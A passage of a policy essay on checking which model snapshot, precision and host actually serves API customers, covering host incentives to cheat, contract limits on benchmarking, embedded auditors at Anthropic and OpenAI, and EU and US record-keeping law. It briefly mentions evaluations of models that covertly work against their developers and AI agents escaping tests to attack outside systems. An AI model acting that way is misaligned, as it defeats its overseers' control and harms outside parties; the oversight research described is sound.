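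Providers also have reasons they are less likely to advertise. Abraham and Bucknall propose specific triggers for disclosure, such as any change to a system prompt or classifier, and expect providers to resist them because they would raise compliance costs, expose companies to more audits, and take away some of the flexibility that silent updates allow. The compliance costs are a fair concern, especially for a small host, but the proposal is partly meant to reduce that flexibility.

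### When does honest serving pay?

Secrecy also makes cheating more profitable. Suppose a host charges the insurer $1 per million tokens and the insurer uses a billion tokens a month, so the host receives $1,000. Serving the advertised model costs the host $800, leaving a profit of $200. Serving a cheaper version would halve the cost to $400 and triple the profit to $600.

Suppose also that the insurer has a 5% chance of leaving each month for unrelated reasons. An honest host can expect to keep it for 20 months and earn $4,000. If the host switches to the cheaper version, the insurer has some chance of noticing each month, and if it does, it pays that month's bill and leaves.

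Let $h$ be the honest monthly profit, $g$ the monthly saving from cheating, $r$ the chance that a satisfied customer stays another month, and $d$ the monthly chance of detection. Honest serving pays at least as well when

$$\frac{h}{1-r}\;\ge\;\frac{h+g}{1-r(1-d)},\qquad\text{or}\qquad d\;\ge\;\frac{g}{h}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

Here $h$ is $200, $g$ is $400 and $r$ is 0.95, so the insurer needs at least a 10.5% chance of detecting the switch each month. At 10.5%, a cheating host keeps the insurer as a customer for about 6.7 months and earns $4,000, the same as an honest host.

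The required detection rate depends on the host's margin. If honest serving costs $500 instead of $800, 2.6% is enough. If it costs $900, the insurer needs 24%. A price war can therefore make honest serving harder to sustain, because a host has less future profit to lose if it is caught cheating, while cheating still saves the same share of its costs.

Short-term customers are in a worse position. If more than a third of customers would leave each month anyway, cheating pays in the original example even when every customer detects it in the first month. An anonymous reseller who can reopen under another name may be in this situation. Refunds would help. If a customer buys for only one month and gets the full $1,000 back after detecting the switch, honesty pays once the chance of detection reaches 40%.

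But a customer can claim a refund only if the host broke a promise. A host that never stated its precision can switch to 4-bit weights without breaking one. Hosts therefore have a reason to leave precision unstated even while they serve 16-bit weights, and the insurer has a reason to require a stated precision in the contract.

False alarms raise the required detection rate further, because honest hosts lose customers too. If a monthly test wrongly flags 5% of honest hosts, and the insurer leaves after any flag, it rises from 10.5% to about 26%. A test that flags cheating hosts no more often than honest ones gives a host no reason to be honest, however often the insurer runs it. The rank-based test had this problem with some 8-bit models.

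Suppose instead that the insurer has a perfect test and runs it each month on one randomly chosen answer the host has already given. If the host cheats on 10% of requests, the test has a 10% chance of catching it that month. The host saves only a tenth as much as before, so about a 1% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. The same reasoning works for any share of requests, so in this example one perfect check a month makes honesty the better choice. Recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs come closest to such a check, so they are useful even if a provider applies them to very few responses.

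The example assumes that the host cares only about profit and loses only one customer when caught. If the insurer publishes its evidence and other customers leave too, a lower detection rate is enough to deter the host. A contract that forbids the insurer from testing or publishing has the opposite effect.

### Do the contracts allow testing?

According to Abraham and Bucknall, who consulted nine developers' terms in May 2026, six restrict benchmarking, either directly or through a ban on competitive use. Cohere's terms had the clearest restriction, forbidding use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI had broader clauses about competing products. Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 had neither.

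Of the six developers with restrictions, only one mentions benchmarking explicitly. Abraham and Bucknall argue only that the other five developers' clauses could plausibly extend to it. An insurer that tests its own assistant isn't building a competing model, so an ordinary reading of those five contracts would probably allow the test. A researcher who works for a rival developer, or who trains a small model to classify the answers, has more reason to worry. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that bans on building competing AI systems are standard across the industry.

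Hosts can have similar terms. Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", although it was the only one of seven hosts to publish the precision of its models. On a strict reading, the contract may prohibit customers from testing that precision claim. Cohere had the highest percentage score in the audit of disclosure, but it also has the most explicit ban on outside testing.

Developers sometimes enforce these clauses. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API under its competing-product clause. Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that benchmarking was among the concerns. OpenAI is one of Anthropic's main competitors, so the case is weak evidence about how Anthropic would treat a university researcher. Still, a researcher who depends on one account may avoid work that could risk losing it.

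Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, a tester might have to publish the method, have no commercial purpose, and notify the provider within a fixed period. Copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower protection already contain comparable exemptions. Longpre and colleagues had already proposed a safe harbor for AI evaluation in 2024.

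Two of these conditions would hinder tests of the serving path. If the tester has to notify the provider beforehand, the provider can send the tester's requests to the genuine model, so the notice should come after the tester has collected the answers. The ban on commercial purposes would exclude the insurer, any company it hires to check its host, and gateways that compare hosts as a business, which are among those with the most reason to test regularly. A better rule would allow commercial testing but forbid using the answers to train a competing model.

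A safe harbor would protect people who test from outside. It wouldn't let them see hidden prompts, routing records or weights, so answering some questions would still require an auditor with access to the company's systems.

### Auditors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In a confidential audit, the company shows its secrets to an outsider, who publishes conclusions without revealing them. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions.

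Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any findings depended on it.

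OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one of the assessors, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

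The table lists the terms for each assessor. Those for Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, come partly from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the others.

| Assessor | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Risk assessments, including the speed of AI research | No veto; Anthropic can redact |
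| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal calculations | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact and request delays |
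| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

The assessors have negotiated some useful protections. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company can read evidence the public can't. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, though it covers computing costs and the staff need its approval.

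None of the announced assessments checks which system answers customers. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Apollo will look at deployment, but only inside OpenAI. Transluce can publish results about released models, but it is studying the quality of OpenAI's tests, not whether the API serves the tested snapshot. METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough to include production serving, but its November assessment covered the pace of research.

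#### Would a confidential audit of serving work?

Confidential audits may suit production serving better than the subjects these assessors are studying. In METR's assessment, the evidence was itself commercially valuable. An auditor of the serving path could inspect secret records and publish a number that reveals almost nothing about them, so the developer would have little reason to redact it. For example, the auditor could choose 500 responses at random and report that all 500 came from the snapshot named in the system card. If the checks were reliable, readers could conclude with 95% confidence that the true share of mismatches was below about 0.6%.

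Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the enthusiasm for outside auditors is premature. She argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that safety standards can't develop if everyone relies on opaque judgment. She is writing about the risk of humanity losing control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement. Her objection applies much less to an audit of serving, because "this snapshot answered these requests" is either true or false. But it does show that the developer must commit to a precise claim, covering the snapshot, precision, hidden prompt, classifiers and dates, before an auditor can check it.

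Even a good audit goes out of date, because a developer could pass in October and change a classifier in November. The auditor would have to return without warning or sample responses continuously. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in response to METR's arrangement that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. For the serving path, the auditor could install an automatic check that keeps sampling responses and reports any mismatch.

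An audit of Anthropic or OpenAI also covers only what those companies run. If the insurer buys access through a gateway, even a perfect audit of the developer can't show that the gateway sent the request there. An anonymous reseller is unlikely to let METR work inside the company, so its customers will have to rely on outside tests or buy from someone else.

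## What records does the law require?

A reseller can refuse an auditor more easily than a regulator with legal powers. The EU's AI Act, three American state laws on frontier AI, US consumer protection law and the federal rules of evidence all affect what a provider has reason to record, but none expressly requires a record of the version, host and precision behind a response. The AI Act comes closest, with a duty to keep logs that starts in December 2027 and covers only certain uses of AI.

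| Rule | Whom it binds | Responses or models? | Does it name version, serving path and provider? | Who can see the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Events during use | No | The company, and regulators on request |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | The system as a whole | Only the system's provider | Deployers |
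| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Models | The model, but not the serving path | Authorities, and companies that build on the model |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers of frontier models | Models | The model, but not the serving path | The public in part, and state agencies |
| FTC rule on deception | Most businesses | Any claim to customers | It requires no record | Nobody, unless there is an investigation |
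| Federal Rules of Evidence | Whoever offers the evidence | Can be a single response | As much as the court needs | The court and the parties |

### Logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act's most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people for jobs or credit. The insurer's assistant probably isn't one, because the Act's list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not questions about a home policy. The main rule for the burst-pipe answer is Article 50. According to the European Commission, chatbot providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, and must put a machine-readable mark on generated output. The mark shows that an AI wrote the answer but doesn't identify which AI it was.

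The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", in enough detail for their purpose. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. That list includes the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it, but not the software version.

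The aai-institute's guide to record-keeping concludes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. There is still a good argument that a log must include the model's version. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the Act's definition of a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider didn't foresee in its conformity assessment (the check against the rules before release) and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A log without the version couldn't show that one model had replaced another. The argument is weaker for precision or the host's identity, because changes to these are less likely to affect compliance. A provider could also plan for fallbacks in its assessment, in which case a fallback wouldn't be a substantial modification.

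*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists model versions among the usual contents of logs, along with inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls and errors. It argues that such logs are insufficient because many failures come from confusion between people and AI over who does what. A simpler problem for the serving path is that the logged version is usually just the name the provider returned.

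Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the only record of a fallback is on a gateway's servers, a company that buys access from the gateway has no duty to keep it. *Article 13* also requires that deployers receive instructions for use, which identify the system's provider and help them interpret its output. The instructions describe the system in general, so they can't explain a particular response.

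*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It didn't change the wording of the logging rules. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If a host replaces the model without notice, the company using it could lose its exemption without knowing or, because nobody recorded the change, keep one it no longer qualifies for.

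Technical standards could still specify what a log must contain. A company that follows a published EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The people drafting the logging standard could therefore still add fields for the snapshot, host, precision and fallback without waiting for a new law.

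### Documentation for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the Act applies to developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must also give information to companies that build products on the model. Annexes XI and XII list the minimum contents, which in both cases include the release date, methods of distribution, architecture and number of parameters. Annex XII also requires the versions of relevant software, where applicable. This information helps the insurer's engineers connect a model to their product, but it doesn't show what produced a particular response to a customer.

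The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules, is a little more specific. Its documentation form includes the model's unique name, a list of the public versions covered, and any available evidence of the model's authenticity. For downloadable files, that evidence could be a hash. For a hosted service, the suggested evidence is the endpoint's web address, which shows where to send a request but not which weights will process it. European Parliament Research adds that following the Code doesn't create the legal presumption that following a published standard would.

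Most hosts of open-weight models are outside Article 53, because they neither developed the model nor released it. A host that modifies a model heavily can become its provider. The Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which Abraham and Bucknall note mainly suits fine-tuning. Quantization needs only a tiny fraction of the threshold, so a host can reduce a model to 4 bits without taking on the developer's duties. Article 53 also exempts open-source models from both kinds of documentation unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

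Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its API or source code, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to establish which snapshot a developer tested. They are less useful for finding out what happened to one customer's request, since the developer may not have kept a record of it.

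The July amendment gave the AI Office further powers over products such as ChatGPT, where one company develops both the model and the system around it. Under the text in the Official Journal, the Office can inspect premises, demand explanations, and order a company to keep any data needed to assess its compliance. Such an order could stop the company from deleting serving logs, but it couldn't recover logs that never existed. These powers don't normally cover an independent gateway, or a product that one company builds on another's model.

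The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exemption covers developers' internal tests even when AI agents escape from them and attack outside systems. A model that serves paying customers is already on the market, so the exemption doesn't cover it. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a provider probably can't rely on it when trying a new version on 1% of its customers.

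### Three state laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report includes details such as the release date and intended uses, and large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require them to name the API snapshot they assessed.

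SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but the developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is a sensible rule, and lawmakers could apply it to records of the serving path.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These are events such as a death caused by a loss of control over a model, so the routing fault that degraded Claude in August 2025 wouldn't have counted. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It covers the same kind of event, so developers still wouldn't have to report an ordinary change of model as an incident.

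Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to do so. The audits will be mandatory, unlike the outside assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI arranged voluntarily. They will be more useful to customers if they cover production serving as well as safety procedures. A developer could make that easier by stating in its published safety framework that it serves the same snapshot it evaluated.

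None of the three laws would cover a gateway or host that develops no frontier models of its own.

### Is a misleading model name illegal?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something material, meaning likely to affect the customer's choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. This matters because audits of resellers can show that an endpoint probably ran the wrong model, but they rarely show why.

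A seller that advertises GPT-4o-mini and knowingly or carelessly delivers Qwen2.5-7B has made a false claim about the product, so the case against it would be strong. The case would be harder if a host runs a model at 4 bits and has never mentioned precision, because the FTC would have to show that customers reasonably expected higher precision and that the difference mattered to them. A clearly documented alias or a visible fallback is probably lawful. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), suggests that a substitution could still be a "dark pattern" if the provider buries the disclosure and sets a default that works against the customer.

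This law doesn't require anyone to keep a record, and it gives hosts another reason not to state their precision. A rule requiring them to state it would solve that problem. Customers can't sue under the FTC's own statute, but many states have similar laws that let them. Neither kind of law helps much against an anonymous reseller in another country.

### Can AI output serve as evidence without a known version?

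商傳媒 also warns that a lawyer who can't identify the model, version and precision behind a document may have a broken chain of evidence. It cites Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate an item by describing the process or system that produced it and showing that the process or system "produces an accurate result".

The warning is right for only some disputes. Suppose the insurer's customer sues because the assistant told her that her policy covered the burst pipe. She wants to prove that she received this answer, not that it was correct, so she doesn't need to know which model snapshot produced it. Under the general rule, she needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that her screenshot of the answer is genuine, and her own testimony may be enough.

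The version matters if the insurer uses AI output to prove a fact, such as a model's estimate of the water damage based on photographs. The insurer would then have to show that the system gives accurate estimates, and test results from a different snapshot or host would be weak support. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify the output of an electronic process in writing, so the insurer doesn't need to call a witness, but it still needs evidence that the system it used is accurate.

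In August 2025, the federal courts' rulemaking committee published for comment a draft Rule 707 that would raise the standard. When a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, the evidence would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. The party would have to show that the system used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the facts. That would be difficult if the model were unknown, so companies that expect to use AI output in court would have a good reason to record the serving path that produced it.

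### A refused loan

Suppose in 2028 a bank in the EU uses a tool it built itself to assess loan applications. The tool sends each application to an open-weight model through a gateway. The bank tested the tool with Host A, which runs the model at 16 bits. Host A becomes overloaded, so the gateway sends one application to Host B, which runs the same model at 4 bits. The applicant's score falls just below the bank's cutoff, and the bank refuses the loan.

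Credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes. The bank is a deployer because it uses the system. It is also the provider, because the definitions quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu include a company that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use. It therefore has both sets of duties, but most of the facts about this response are elsewhere:

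| Company | What the AI Act requires it to hold | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Technical documentation, and any logs under its control | The application, the score and the decision |
| Gateway | No logs; its agreement with the bank may require them | Host A's failure and the switch to Host B |
| Host A | No logs | The reason it couldn't answer |
| Host B | No logs | Precision, prompt template and software build |
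| Model's developer | Model documentation, unless the open-source exemption applies | Hash of the original weights |

The first gap in the record occurs at the gateway. The bank's log may show the correct model name, the time and the score, but not that the host changed. The gateway's operator knows about the switch, but the Act's logging duty falls on the provider and deployer of the high-risk system, and the operator is neither. The second gap occurs at Host B, because the gateway's operator may know which host answered but not the precision at which it ran the model.

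Article 25(4) could repair the first break. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The July amendment made breaches of this rule subject to fines. The gateway and Host B both seem to supply such a service, but Host B may have a contract only with the gateway, and the bank may not know that Host B exists. The bank would have to require the gateway to impose the same terms on every host it might use.

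The bank would have less help if it had bought a general-purpose assistant and turned it into a credit-scoring system. It would become the provider of the high-risk system, and the assistant's maker would normally have to supply documentation and technical access. But under the amended Article 25(2), the maker doesn't have to supply either if it has clearly barred customers from turning the assistant into a high-risk system.

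The applicant has a right to know that the bank used a high-risk system on her, and she can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision, but she can't demand the log. A financial supervisor could obtain the bank's records, though those might show only that the request went to the gateway. The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires financial institutions to store these logs with the documentation they already keep under financial services law, possibly for years. But a gateway could delete its own record after a month.

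For credit decisions, the bank's simplest solution is to approve one host and switch off fallback. An overload would then delay an application instead of changing how the bank assesses it. If the bank can't accept delays, it could test both hosts, include both in its conformity assessment, and require the gateway to return the host, snapshot and precision with every response. It should save these details immediately. Schmalbach cautions that route receipts aren't enough for compliance on their own. The bank would still have to show that its scores were accurate and that competent people supervised the system.

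### When should a change trigger a duty?

Laws often attach duties to a "substantial" or "material" change without explaining how large that is. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

- **Capability triggers** apply when an update moves benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly changes what a model refuses, or adds a dangerous capability. The provider must then repeat the full safety evaluation.
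- **Drift triggers** apply when answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a set threshold, even if the model's name stays the same. The provider must update its documentation.
- **Component triggers** apply when the provider changes a part such as a system prompt, classifier, routing policy or tokenizer. The provider must disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger is the most useful of the three because it covers the parts of the service that a snapshot identifier leaves out. It would have required notice when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, for example. But the proposed list doesn't include precision or serving software. A host could reduce precision from 16 to 8 bits without having to give notice, unless the change was large enough to set off another trigger.

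It could also produce too many notices. Large providers adjust their routing all the time, and the load-balancing change that worsened Claude's fault in August 2025 was routine. If every such change needs a public notice, customers will stop reading them. A better rule would require a private log of every change, and a notice to customers only for changes to the model, precision, hidden prompt, safeguards or fallback rules.

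#### Could providers game the tests?

Abraham and Bucknall accept that providers may optimise for the trigger tests while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. A provider could train an updated model until its answers to the known prompts match the old model's. It could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the old version. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders private tests, which they say would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

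Private tests could be unfair to companies, which should be able to know what the law requires of them. A regulator could publish the topics, the scoring method and the threshold, and keep only the questions secret, as examiners do.

Changing the questions also makes the scores noisier. Suppose a model answers 80% of a very large pool of questions correctly, and the regulator draws 500 new ones for each test. Even if the model never changes, two test scores will differ by more than 2 percentage points about 43% of the time. A 2-point threshold would therefore trigger many pointless evaluations. Reducing these false alarms to 5% would take about 3,100 questions per test, or a threshold of 5 points with the original 500. The proposal doesn't settle this trade-off, because its thresholds are only illustrative.

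A provider could also stay under the threshold by making changes gradually. If the limit is 5 points and each update is compared only with the one before, five updates that each lower a safety score by 4 points would lower it by 20 points in total without any of them exceeding the limit. Each update should instead be compared with the last version that had a full published evaluation.

Component triggers are harder to game in these ways because they depend on what the provider did, not on a test score. But a provider can still fail to report a change. An auditor could catch this by comparing the provider's software deployment history with its notices, which would be a good task for the mandatory audits in Illinois.

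#### What would the triggers miss?

All three triggers depend on a change to a deployed system. Fable 5's hidden safeguard was there on the day of release, so it wouldn't have set off a trigger, although replacing it two days later would have. A provider should therefore have to disclose the safeguards and other components in place at launch, as well as later changes to them.

The bank's refused loan shows another gap. Neither Host A nor Host B had changed anything that morning, and the gateway was following its usual fallback policy, so the score may have differed only because the request went to another company. Abraham and Bucknall's proposal is mainly for providers that control their own deployment, and it leaves open-weight models, which many companies can modify and serve, to future work. The bank would need a record of the individual response to find out which host produced this applicant's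 score.
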